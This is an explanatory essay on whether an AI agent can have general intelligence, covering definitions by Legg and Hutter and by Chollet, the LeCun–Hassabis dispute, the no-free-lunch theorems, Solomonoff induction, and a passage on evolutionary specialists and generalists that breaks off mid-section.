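# Can an AI agent be general when the environments it meets differ?

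## What is in dispute when people say that no intelligence is general?

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, general intelligence is the ability of one agent to do, or learn to do, a wide range of tasks in a wide range of environments. Researchers use the phrase to distinguish people, who can learn cookery, surveying or chess, from a machine that can only play chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a machine with similar breadth. Some researchers think no agent has general intelligence, because every capable agent, human or machine, is suited to a limited range of environments. On their view, people look general only to other people. Their opponents answer that the real world has enough common structure for one agent to learn almost any part of it.

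A house guest who wants coffee in a kitchen she has never used is an agent, meaning a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The kitchen is her environment, which is everything she acts on, including how the hob responds when she turns a knob and how much the closed cupboards hide from her. Her task range is the set of things she could get done there, from making coffee to, perhaps, making a soufflé. She doesn't search at random, because she assumes that the cups are near the kettle and that the left-hand knob works the left-hand ring. Such assumptions, which make a learner favour some explanations of its data over others, are its inductive bias. By the third morning, making coffee takes her two minutes instead of the ten it first took. This improvement is an example of adaptation, which means acquiring a skill the agent did not have and is judged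 by how much experience and time that takes.

Someone who calls this guest "general" could mean that she can already do many tasks, such as making tea and boiling an egg. They could mean that she can learn many tasks, including baking bread, which she cannot do today. Or they could mean that she would succeed in every possible kitchen, even one where the cups change cupboards at random each night and the knobs follow no rule. The last claim is false of her and everyone else, but that doesn't show that the other two are false. Much of the argument about general intelligence comes from people switching between these three meanings.

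A general agent can do, or learn to do, a wide range of tasks in a wide range of real environments, and its generality is always a matter of degree. A universal agent is an idealised agent that does well in every computable environment, given enough time and data. A specialised agent is competent, or able to learn, only in a narrow range of environments. A coffee vending machine, which makes coffee faster than the guest but is useless in the kitchen, is about as specialised as an agent can get.

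### Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence

The universal agent has an exact mathematical form. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed the definitions offered by psychologists and AI researchers into the single statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that statement mathematically.

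In their set-up, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent sends back an action. The agent, π, is a rule that uses the whole history so far to assign a probability to each possible next action. The environment, μ, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, so whoever specifies the environment also sets the task by deciding what is rewarded.

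Their worked example is a game with two coins. Each round the player guesses how many heads will come up and wins both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. Now suppose each coin lands heads nine times in ten. Two heads come up in 81% of rounds and one head in only 18%, so the player who always says "one" does badly, while a player who keeps count and switches soon wins about four rounds in five. The two players are equally good in the fair game. Only a second environment tells them apart, and this is why Legg and Hutter add up performance across all of them:

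$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- Υ(π), a capital upsilon, is the universal intelligence of agent π, a single number.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. "Computable" means that a program could generate the environment's probabilities; the outcomes themselves may still be random.
- V, with π above and μ below, is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ over its whole life there.
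- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2 to the power −K(μ) is the weight the environment carries in the sum. Every extra bit of description halves it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million.

An agent therefore scores well by collecting reward in many environments, and the simple ones count most. The measure already takes learning into account, because the agent does not know at the outset which environment it is in. V counts reward from the first turn, so an agent that is slow to work out the rules will usually score lower.

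The weights need a defence because the result depends heavily on them. No one can spread equal weight over an infinite list of environments, so some must count for more. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, and point out that intelligence tests already depend on it. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, a sensible person says 10, though there is a polynomial that fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 next. Not everyone accepts the step from there to a definition of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats their attempt as conscientious but "cannot sympathize with their appeal to Occam's razor". The objection has some force. A preference for simple explanations is useful to an agent only if the environments it meets tend to have simple explanations, and no definition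 can establish that fact about the world.

Legg and Hutter then apply the measure to particular agents. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, collects nearly all the reward available in chess and almost none anywhere else. Its total is very low because chess is complex enough to get little weight. They rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. They remark that Kasparov would still be formidable if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would need its engineers to modify it. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, scores highest. It weights every computable environment by its simplicity and its fit with the history so far, then picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, and no one can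 calculate Υ exactly, because K is not computable.

They were unsure where people belong on this scale. They noted that much of the human brain serves the human senses and so is "quite specialised", and they wondered whether a person would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms. The doubt about human generality is therefore as old as the measure. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, whose chief executive has since defended human generality in public.

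### Chollet's definition: efficiency in acquiring skills

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, saw two ideas in the same summary phrase. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he reads "achieving goals" as skill at particular tasks and "a wide range of environments" as the ability to learn new ones. He finds both ideas throughout the field's history. Marvin Minsky defined AI in 1968 by tasks that would need intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy wanted machines that could do tasks they had never seen and that nobody had prepared them for.

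Chollet sides with McCarthy because a system with enough built-in knowledge or training data can reach any level of skill at a fixed task without being any better at the next one. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have had some broader ability to learn. We make this inference without noticing, but it doesn't hold for a machine that became good at chess some other way.

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a scope, or set of tasks, taking into account priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. Priors are whatever the system knew before it began, and experience is what it went through while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far a task departs from anything that experience covered. His formal version uses algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that includes Kolmogorov complexity. Roughly, it divides each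 task's generalisation difficulty by priors plus experience, weights the result by the skill reached and the value of the task, and averages over the scope. If a trained pastry cook and someone who had never held a whisk both produce a decent soufflé, the novice has shown more intelligence in Chollet's sense, though the pastry cook may still be the more useful person to have in the kitchen.

Chollet's definition differs from Legg and Hutter's in scope. Their sum runs over every computable environment, while Chollet wants a scope that human beings would recognise. He built a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), around priors as close as he could get to those that people are born with. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival accounts of AGI, raises the concern that performance-based definitions are so loose that existing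 systems trivially pass. The concern about Chollet's family of definitions is the reverse, that a test tied so tightly to one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles.

### The quarrel from 2017 to 2026

Two years before he published that definition, Chollet had denied that general intelligence exists at all. The occasion was an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", directed against the idea that an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would improve itself in a rapid loop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long argued that such a loop was a serious prospect, reproduced long passages and answered them one at a time in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI.)

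"Intelligence is situational", Chollet wrote, and "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. An octopus has an intelligence specialised in being an octopus, and a human has one specialised in "the problem of being human". He cited the no-free-lunch theorem, that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He also asked whether a newborn human brain, placed in the body of an octopus on the sea floor, would even learn to use its eight limbs. The brain comes with hardcoded expectations of hands that grab and eyes on a moving head, and Chollet thought human intelligence needs those expectations to get started.

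Yudkowsky conceded that people are not "absolutely general" and that human intelligence would fail in a universe where the future bore no compact relation to the past. But people, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon. Natural selection never prepared them for it, yet learning from past experience still works there because the Moon has enough in common with the Earth at a deep level. In this sense, humans solve a more general problem than octopuses do, and the comparison only needs to hold in the universe we live in.

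Yudkowsky used coin flips to illustrate precisely what "more general" means. One predictor always assigns heads a probability of 0.73, which is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias and very inaccurate for most others. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula in probability, instead learns the bias from the flips, and after M heads and N tails it gives the next flip a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of being heads. It needs a couple of hundred flips to catch up with the first predictor on the 0.73 coin, but it also works for coins with any other bias. A person is more general still. If the sequence heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, a person sees the pattern and predicts each flip, while Laplace's rule settles on a probability of one-third for heads. Yudkowsky ranks Solomonoff induction above the person. It is an uncomputable procedure that favours the shortest program consistent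 with the data, much as AIXI does. All four predictors have an inductive bias, and this doesn't prevent one from being more general than another.

Yudkowsky also uses the coins to answer the point about the octopus. The part of the brain that controls movement may be like the predictor stuck at 0.73, and could never learn to control eight arms. Or it may be like Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails, strongly biased towards a human body but able to learn another with enough experience. He does not claim to know which. This is the most useful distinction in the exchange, because "specialised" covers both cases, and an agent would behave very differently in each when its environment changes.

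LeCun, who won the Turing Award and was for years Meta's best-known AI researcher, reached Chollet's conclusion by a different argument. In a talk in Paris in February 2025, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that he and his colleagues disliked the term AGI because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized"; he preferred "advanced machine intelligence". That December, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he told a podcast more bluntly that the concept "makes absolutely no sense", since people use it to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is specialised. He called our belief that we are general "simply an illusion". For LeCun, intelligence is the ability to predict the results of one's actions and to plan with those predictions. His evidence against human generality included how poorly we play chess compared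 with machines.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent around whatever it is learning. But he argued that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program, given unlimited memory. He concluded that their architecture can, in principle, learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

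Hassabis draws a good distinction, but his argument for human generality blurs it, because learning anything computable with unlimited time and data is very nearly what a universal agent does. His appeal to Turing machines also proves less than it seems to. A laptop is an approximate Turing machine too, and although it can run every learning program that fits in its memory, it learns nothing until somebody installs one. What a machine could compute is different from what it will learn from the experience it gets, and the coffee drinker in a strange kitchen cares about the second. Hassabis's other remark, that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering went on to produce science and the 747, is a stronger argument because it is evidence about actual learning in actual environments.

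LeCun's side put its case at length in February 2026. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, with LeCun as one of the four authors, defend five positions:

1. Human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way.
2. An intelligence can be extremely useful without being general.
3. Neither industry nor academia agrees on what AGI means.
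4. The existing definitions are inadequate.
5. The field should aim at "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead, and self-supervised learning and world models are promising ways to get there.

They defend the first position by arguing that talk of human generality is circular, because people define generality by the tasks humans care about and then find that humans excel at them. Evolution fitted us to survive in the physical world, and our sense of what is difficult reflects that history. Walking, for example, feels easy to us but is hard for machines, and the reverse is true of chess. They reply to Hassabis and Musk that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its finite memory, time and attention limit it to a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that we "feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots".

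That reply refutes the claim that an agent can be universal, but not the claim that one can be general. There are so many possible functions that every finite agent, including the octopus and any future AI, covers only a vanishing share of them. Because all agents score practically zero on this measure, it cannot show that any one of them is narrow. Showing that would require measuring how many of the problems that actually arise in the world the agent covers.

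The paper sorts definitions of AGI by whether the system must do tasks straight away or be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: any task, any important task, any task humans can do, or only the important tasks humans can do. It judges each definition by whether it is feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess. Besides the definitions of Legg and Hutter and of Chollet, it considers those of Hassabis, OpenAI, and two academic-style papers, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) and by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues (2024).

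| What counts as intelligence or AGI | Fault | Goldfeder and colleagues' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Inconsistent | Human cognition is not general; the target is also too narrow |
| Doing nearly any cognitive task that people can do (Hassabis) | Inconsistent | It covers only human tasks, and leaves out physical ones |
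| Efficiency in acquiring skills over a scope of tasks (Chollet) | Inconsistent | Chollet himself grants that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Inconsistent; not assessable | It covers only paid tasks, and testers would face an ever-growing list of them |
| Broad range combined with performance at or above human level (Morris and colleagues) | Not feasible | Finite resources cannot buy direct performance on that scale |
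| Achieving goals in a wide range of environments (Legg and Hutter) | Not feasible | No finite system is strong in all computable environments |

Most of the entries marked "inconsistent" depend on the word "general". If Hendrycks and colleagues had called their target "educated-adult intelligence", it could still be criticized as narrow, but not as inconsistent. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this objection. They answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, because a belief in human generality has led people to aim at imitating humans, which is less than AI could achieve. That is a reasonable point about research strategy, but it isn't evidence about how broadly any agent can learn. The charge against Legg and Hutter fails because Υ is a scale, and a scale can be useful even if nobody reaches the top. The real problem with Υ, as they admitted, is that no one can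 compute it.

The proposed replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human ability. The authors measure progress by how fast the agent acquires new skills. They expect help from self-supervised learning, in which a system finds structure in unlabelled data, and from world models, which an agent uses internally to predict the results of its actions, though they do not tie SAI to any one architecture. Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry, and they expect such systems to consist of specialists or to build specialists inside themselves.

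They describe their definition as closest to Chollet's, without the word "general" or his habit of benchmarking against people. It also omits the denominator of his ratio, which includes prior experience. Suppose two systems each learn a new card game in an hour, but one has already trained on a million card games. They learn equally fast, but the inexperienced one scores far higher on Chollet's ratio. That difference may not matter to someone who only wants the game learned, but it should matter to someone who wants to predict how the two will cope with something other than cards. SAI also covers tasks outside the human domain only if those tasks have "utility", which the paper openly leaves undefined, so the range of tasks an SAI must be able to learn has no fixed limit.

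### What is left when the word is set aside

No one in this dispute believes that a finite agent can do well in every possible environment, and Hassabis and Yudkowsky both explicitly reject the idea. Nor does anyone deny that people can learn a great deal. Goldfeder and colleagues describe humans as capable of "accomplishing or quickly learning a wide range of incredible things", and they cite Steve Wozniak's proposal to send a machine into a random kitchen to make coffee as a reminder of how well human intelligence adapts to unseen environments. An agent that fits this description is general as defined above. A single system with SAI would also be general, and much more so than any person. The two camps mostly agree that general intelligence exists in this modest sense, but they use different words for it.

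The confusion between doing and learning is less clear-cut, and it has continued since the exchange on X. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports the argument as it stood in May 2026, when Hassabis expected AGI to be possible within five years and LeCun denied that current AI is intelligent. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, took a position between them. He said that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI, but that they still lacked the ability to learn from experience and to produce real breakthroughs. A model can do an enormous range of things on request and still learn poorly after its training ends, so whether someone calls it "general" will depend on which of these abilities they have in mind.

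A single striking failure also cannot settle whether a person or a machine has general intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, argues that capable AI systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such errors alone do not show a lack of general intelligence, just as a high score on one kind of test does not show breadth. Likewise, Magnus Carlsen's loss to a chess program does not show that he lacks general intelligence. One failure is enough to refute the claim that an agent succeeds in every environment, but assessing the claim that it succeeds in a wide range of them requires looking at its performance across many.

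The remaining dispute is mostly about amounts. Everybody accepts that an agent needs some experience to get from a broad starting point to a particular skill. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky objects that Chollet moved from "some" to "a lot" without showing it. An AI that took three days to master an octopus's body would hardly count as narrow. How much experience an agent needs depends on how much its new environment shares with its old ones, and on whether experience can change its biases, as in Laplace's rule with a head start, or they stay fixed, like an estimate that remains at 0.73. It is also unclear how much performance an agent loses on each task by covering many, and how much of human breadth comes from the brain rather than the surrounding culture. Observation and experiment can answer these questions, at least in part. Chollet in 2017 and Goldfeder and colleagues in 2026 thought that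 mathematics had already answered some of them, both citing the no-free-lunch theorem.

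## Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a general agent?

The no-free-lunch theorems are results from the 1990s about methods of search and learning. They show that if every possible problem counts equally, all methods do equally well on average, and none beats picking at random. Chollet cited this in 2017 as proof that general intelligence does not exist. Goldfeder and colleagues use the same result against any definition of AGI that covers everything computable. Their objection holds against a universal agent, but Chollet's conclusion doesn't follow, because a general agent has to cope only with the real world, which is very different from a random draw of possible problems.

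### What Wolpert and Macready proved

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the best-known version, which is about search. Imagine a surveyor looking for the lowest point of a park in thick fog, where she can measure the height of the ground only at the spot she is standing on. Let X be the finite set of spots and Y the finite set of possible heights. A problem, f, assigns one height to each spot. An algorithm, a, is a rule that picks the next spot from the spots and heights so far, and going back to an old spot doesn't count as a measurement. After m measurements the surveyor has a list of heights, d. For any two algorithms, any m and any list d,

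$$\sum_{f} P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_{f} P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

P is the probability that the algorithm produces exactly that list on problem f. The sum gives every possible f the same weight, so it amounts to a uniform average over all problems. Any score that depends only on the heights found therefore has the same average for every algorithm. For example, a surveyor who always walks downhill will, on average over all problems, find low ground no sooner than one who always walks uphill.

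This follows from counting the possible parks. If the park has 100 spots and each has one of 10 heights, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible parks. A list of five heights fixes five spots and leaves the other 95 free, so exactly 10<sup>95</sup> parks produce that list, whichever spots the algorithm visits. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) equivalently states that if f (here, the park) is drawn uniformly at random, the observed values have the same probability distribution for every algorithm. Nearly all of these parks are a jumble, with pits beside peaks. Knowing the height of one spot doesn't help predict the height of the next, so an algorithm can't use the heights it has seen to search better.

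Algorithms can tie even when the average doesn't cover every possible problem. Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, when the problems in a set are equally likely, all algorithms tie if and only if the set contains every reshuffling of every problem in it. If the set contains one real park, it must also contain every park made by dealing out that park's heights to its spots at random. On real ground, by contrast, one step rarely takes anyone from a valley floor to a summit. Igel and Toussaint report that the sets that meet this condition are a negligible share of all sets of problems, and that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy it.

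### A case with eight functions

A matching theorem holds for supervised learning, in which a learner sees some labelled examples and predicts the labels of others. With three inputs, each labelled "yes" or "no", there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions. If the first two labels are both "yes", only two of the eight functions fit, and they disagree about the third label. Whichever label a learner predicts, it is right for one function and wrong for the other. The same happens after any other pair of labels, so every learner averages 50% accuracy on the third label across the eight functions. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the general result that, with |Y| possible labels, the expected error on unseen inputs is (|Y| − 1)/|Y| for any algorithm and any training data. This is one-half for two labels and nine-tenths for ten.

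A different prior, meaning the probability of each function before anyone sees a label, changes the result. One such prior puts a weight of 1/4 on "always yes" and 1/4 on "always no", and spreads the remaining 1/2 evenly over all eight functions. Each constant function then has 1/4 + 1/16 = 5/16, and each of the other six has 1/16. After "yes, yes", the surviving functions have weights of 5/16 and 1/16, so the chance of a third "yes" is 5/6. After "yes, no", it is still one-half. Overall, the same learner that bets on repetition now gets the third label right three times in four, because this prior favors repeated labels. Wolpert and Macready describe this geometrically, with an algorithm's performance depending on how well it is aligned with the probabilities of the problems it meets.

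The theorem is still relevant even though the real world isn't uniform, because non-uniformity alone doesn't favour any particular method. Wolpert (2020) makes this point in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, while agreeing that the uniform average is only a mathematical tool, not a belief about the world. If the two extra weights of 1/4 are moved to "yes, yes, no" and "no, no, yes", the chance of a third "yes" after two drops to 1/6, and the learner who bets on repetition does worse than random guessing. Wolpert proves that if we average over all possible priors, as well as over all problems, every search algorithm again performs equally well.

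Wolpert's most striking example compares two ways of choosing between theories. One scientist picks the theory that best predicts data she kept aside, and another picks the one that predicts it worst. Without some assumption about the world, nobody can prove that the first scientist will do better on new data, but everyone would still choose her method. Wolpert says the assumption behind this choice is hard to write down mathematically, although no one disputes it.

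### What each step towards generality costs

So an agent needs an assumption, and the assumption might be wrong. However, a wrong assumption can lose much less than a right one gains. We can measure this by giving a predictor a loss of log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits for each label, where p is the probability it gave to the label that occurred. A predictor that always says 50–50 loses one bit per label. The prior that favours constant functions gives the sequence "yes, yes, no" a probability of 1/16, so it loses four bits, while the 50–50 predictor loses three. Its loss can never exceed the 50–50 predictor's by more than one bit, however long the sequence, because half its weight is on the uniform prior. If a hundred labels are all "yes", the 50–50 predictor loses 100 bits and the prior that favours constants loses less than two. This difference barely affects the uniform average because sequences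 with an obvious pattern are a tiny share of all sequences.

Yudkowsky's MIRI reply to Chollet describes a series of four predictors whose losses are easy to compare. The first two are a fixed guess of 0.73 and Laplace's rule. Laplace's rule starts by assuming that every bias of the coin is equally likely, so after M heads and N tails it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). That probability is 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and 151/227, or about two-thirds, after 150 heads and 75 tails. The table compares the two predictors over 200 flips in which heads come up in exactly the stated proportion. Each entry is how many more bits of log loss a predictor has than someone who knew the rule behind the flips in advance.

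| Environment | Always 0.73 | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coin with 73% heads | 0 | about 4 |
| Coin with 7% heads | about 285 | about 4 |
| Fair coin | about 34 | about 4 |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeating | about 282 | about 188 |

Laplace's rule therefore gives up about four bits to be competent with every possible coin. It can handle infinitely many different coins with two counters because the coins have something in common. This also shows what is wrong with another argument that Goldfeder and colleagues attach to the theorem, that an agent with finite energy can give practically none to each task if it spreads that energy over infinitely many tasks. The argument assumes that every task needs its own share of energy.

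In the last row, Laplace's rule still has a loss of almost one bit per flip because it ignores the order of the flips, while a person who has spotted the pattern has almost no loss. Spotting patterns helps only in a world that contains them.

Solomonoff induction, at the top of the ladder, makes predictions by combining programs. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, sets out how it works. List every program that assigns probabilities to sequences, and give program i a starting weight w<sub>i</sub>, which is larger for shorter programs. Predict with the weighted average of all of them, and after each flip raise the weights of the programs that predicted it well. On every possible sequence,

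$$\text{loss of the mixture} - \text{loss of program } i \;\le\; \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}$$

A similar limit to the one-bit limit holds for every program at once. A program 100 bits long has a weight of roughly 2<sup>−100</sup>, so the mixture's total loss is never more than about 100 bits above that program's, even over a million flips.

However, no computer can run it. Sterkenburg gives a short version of a proof by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence in which each next symbol is one to which the predictor gave a probability of one-half or less. A computer can generate this sequence, because it can run the predictor, yet the predictor has a log loss of at least one bit on every symbol. So for every such predictor there is a lawful environment that it will never learn. This is a better argument against universal agents than the no-free-lunch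 theorems, since it doesn't depend on an average over noise. But it doesn't rule out a general agent, because the environment has to be built around that particular predictor's weaknesses.

Even Solomonoff induction assumes that a program could generate whatever happens in the world, a stance Sterkenburg calls hard to evaluate. A preference for short programs also helps less with search than with prediction. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, weighted search problems by simplicity and proved that some algorithms then do better than others, but also that no computable algorithm does much better than random. For example, a perfectly flat park with one hole takes few words to describe, but no measurement helps the surveyor until she steps into the hole. Agents therefore need environments that give hints as well as having short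 descriptions.

### Does real data share simple structure?

Whether the real world is like this is partly an empirical question. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that it is, and that modern neural networks already have a suitable bias. Like Legg and Hutter, they use Kolmogorov complexity, which measures data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Random data almost never has a short program, since at most one random string in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. They use this fact to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem, which says that no model of limited size can fit a large enough set of random labels appreciably better than chance. They then used trained networks to compress the labels of real image and tabular datasets, and most of the labels compressed to far less than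 the size random labels would need.

In a more surprising experiment, Goldblum and colleagues tested whether one bias could serve unrelated kinds of data. Convolutional networks are designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels tend to belong together. The researchers took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advert clicks, turned each column into a pixel, and trained small convolutional networks on the resulting images. The networks predicted well even though neighbouring pixels were now unrelated, and a mathematical bound on their error, based only on their simplicity, was close to the actual error.

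They also tested language models on number sequences. They built formulas from the number 2, the position in the sequence, and addition, multiplication and whole-number division, and measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to more complex sequences, and the bias towards simple ones was stronger in its larger versions. Training on human writing could explain some of this bias, but some of it comes from the design of the network, because untrained copies of the older GPT-2, with random weights, also produced simple sequences of zeros and ones far more often than chance would.

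Finally, Goldblum and colleagues consider the idea that a human expert must choose the right method for each problem. They calculate that a program could choose among 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 examples, and that with 99% probability the chosen model's error on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error. A single system can thus contain many specialised methods and learn from the data which to use.

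This is good evidence that many real problems share enough structure for one learner to make progress on them, but it doesn't show how many do. People collected these datasets expecting to find something predictable in them, and data that turns out to be noise doesn't get published as a benchmark. A bias towards simplicity also doesn't guarantee success on every simple problem. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, do a limited amount of computing on each input, which prevents them from carrying out many simple procedures.

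### What could justify a preference for simplicity?

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland don't dispute these findings in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (September 2026). They ask "low complexity relative to what, and why". The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and for any prior there is a language in which the sequences the prior makes most probable have the shortest descriptions. Past success doesn't answer their question, because inferring from past problems to future ones is itself a learning problem, and the no-free-lunch theorem applies to that too.

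They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature is born with a fixed rule for answering questions, and each day's question kills every creature that answers wrongly. If the first generation contains every possible rule in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days have answered three questions correctly, but they do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection can only strengthen an initial bias. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that real biology had such a bias, because chemistry produces simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

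Their own proposal is to favour predictors that are accessible, meaning that a short program can reach them from the information the agent already has. For an AI with a computer and an internet connection, a predictor it could download with one command is accessible. One that contains next year's sports results is not. They prove a bound for Solomonoff induction with access to this background information:

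$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \;\le\; MI^q(p : x) + c$$

- x is the data that the predictors face, and L is the total number of bits a predictor pays on it.
- M<sup>q</sup> is Solomonoff induction with access to the background information q.
- μ<sub>p</sub> is any rival predictor, and p is its code.
- MI<sup>q</sup>(p : x) is the information about x that the rival's code contains and q does not.
- c is a constant that doesn't depend on the rival or the data.

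A rival can therefore beat this predictor substantially only if somebody has already built part of the answer into the rival. This result is more satisfying than an appeal to simplicity alone, but it guarantees only that M<sup>q</sup> will do about as well as its realistic rivals, and in a lawless world they would all do badly. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the result also assumes unlimited computing, and they call the evidence that today's AI systems resemble M<sup>q</sup> preliminary. The word "requires" in their title refers to explaining why learning works, since a learner whose assumptions suit its world will succeed whether or not anyone can justify them. Wolpert had already responded to this type of argument in 2020, saying that weighting hypotheses by program length means adopting one particular prior, which is entirely consistent with his theorems.

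### General relative to which tasks?

If every learner depends on its assumptions, anyone who claims that an agent is general should specify the environments in which it is general. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) makes this a formal requirement. He defines AGI by nine conditions, including success across a wide range of tasks, quick adaptation to new ones and benefit from earlier ones. An agent meets these conditions only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. Majumdar argues that "this agent is an AGI" is neither true nor false unless someone specifies the distribution.

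His proof that the verdict can change with the distribution is correct but easy. He takes one task the agent does well and another it does badly, and compares a world containing only the first with a world containing only the second. Neither world would be a sensible test of breadth. He also shows that if an agent must do well under every possible distribution, which is again the demand for a universal agent, its score is its score on its worst task.

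Majumdar goes further and claims that "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can destroy an agent's generality. His theorem doesn't support this, because it requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. Suppose an agent may fail on 5% of tasks and currently fails on 1%. To disqualify it, a change would have to shift about 4% of the probability onto tasks it cannot do. An arbitrarily small change could disqualify only an agent that is already at the limit.

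Generality is still meaningful even though we need to specify a distribution. A car's fuel consumption depends on the route, so testers publish the route. One car can still use less fuel than another on nearly every road, just as Laplace's rule beats the fixed guess on nearly every coin.

A general agent therefore needs assumptions that hold across many real environments, such as that nearby places are alike and that what worked yesterday will probably work today. It is still unknown how many environments one set of assumptions can cover while being specific enough for the agent to learn from a realistic amount of experience. Putnam's proof rules out covering every computable environment, and limits on computing power must narrow the range a good deal further. Within those limits, the answer depends on how much real environments have in common, which can't be deduced from a theorem about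 all possible problems.

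## When does a varied environment favour generalists over specialists in evolution?

In biology, a specialist is a species that thrives on few foods or in few conditions, and a generalist is one that thrives on many. The terms are relative. The Colorado potato beetle counts as a generalist because it attacks at least 20 species of plant, while its close relatives attack one or two each. Goldfeder and colleagues draw on biology in a section headed "Why Specialization Wins", arguing that limited resources and competition push both organisms and AI systems towards specialisation. Varied environments can favour either specialists or generalists, depending on how the environment varies and how much performance a generalist gives up in each condition.

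### Levins's question and his model

In the 1960s the ecologist Richard Levins asked why every species isn't a flexible generalist if environments vary everywhere. A species that can use more foods in more places ought to outcompete one that can use fewer. He answered that adapting to several environments must have some disadvantage. Visher and Boots (2020) write in *The problem of mediocre generalists* that the question is still central to ecology and evolution.

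Suppose that wet and dry years alternate, and that an insect has one generation a year. A wet-year specialist multiplies by 1.5 in wet years and by 0.5 in dry ones. Its population shrinks even though these factors average 1.0, because growth compounds. A thousand insects become 1,500 after a wet year and 750 after the dry year that follows. The long-run factor per year is the geometric mean, which is the square root of 1.5 × 0.5, or about 0.87. A generalist with the same factor in both kinds of year therefore does better than this specialist only if its factor is above 0.87. After 20 years, 1,000 specialists fall to 56, while 1,000 generalists fall to 122 with a factor of 0.9 and to 39 with a factor of 0.85.

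Now suppose that wet and dry patches lie side by side, in equal numbers, and every insect feeds across many of them. The specialist does well in some patches and badly in others within the same year, so its factor really is 1.0, and it beats the generalist with 0.9. If 70% of the patches are wet, its factor rises to 1.2. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, expresses the two cases as

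$$\text{variation in space: } pW_1 + (1-p)W_2 \qquad\qquad \text{variation in time: } W_1^{\,p}\, W_2^{\,1-p}$$

- W<sub>1</sub> and W<sub>2</sub> are the fitness of one type of organism in condition 1 and condition 2.
- p is the share of the environment, or of the time, that is in condition 1.

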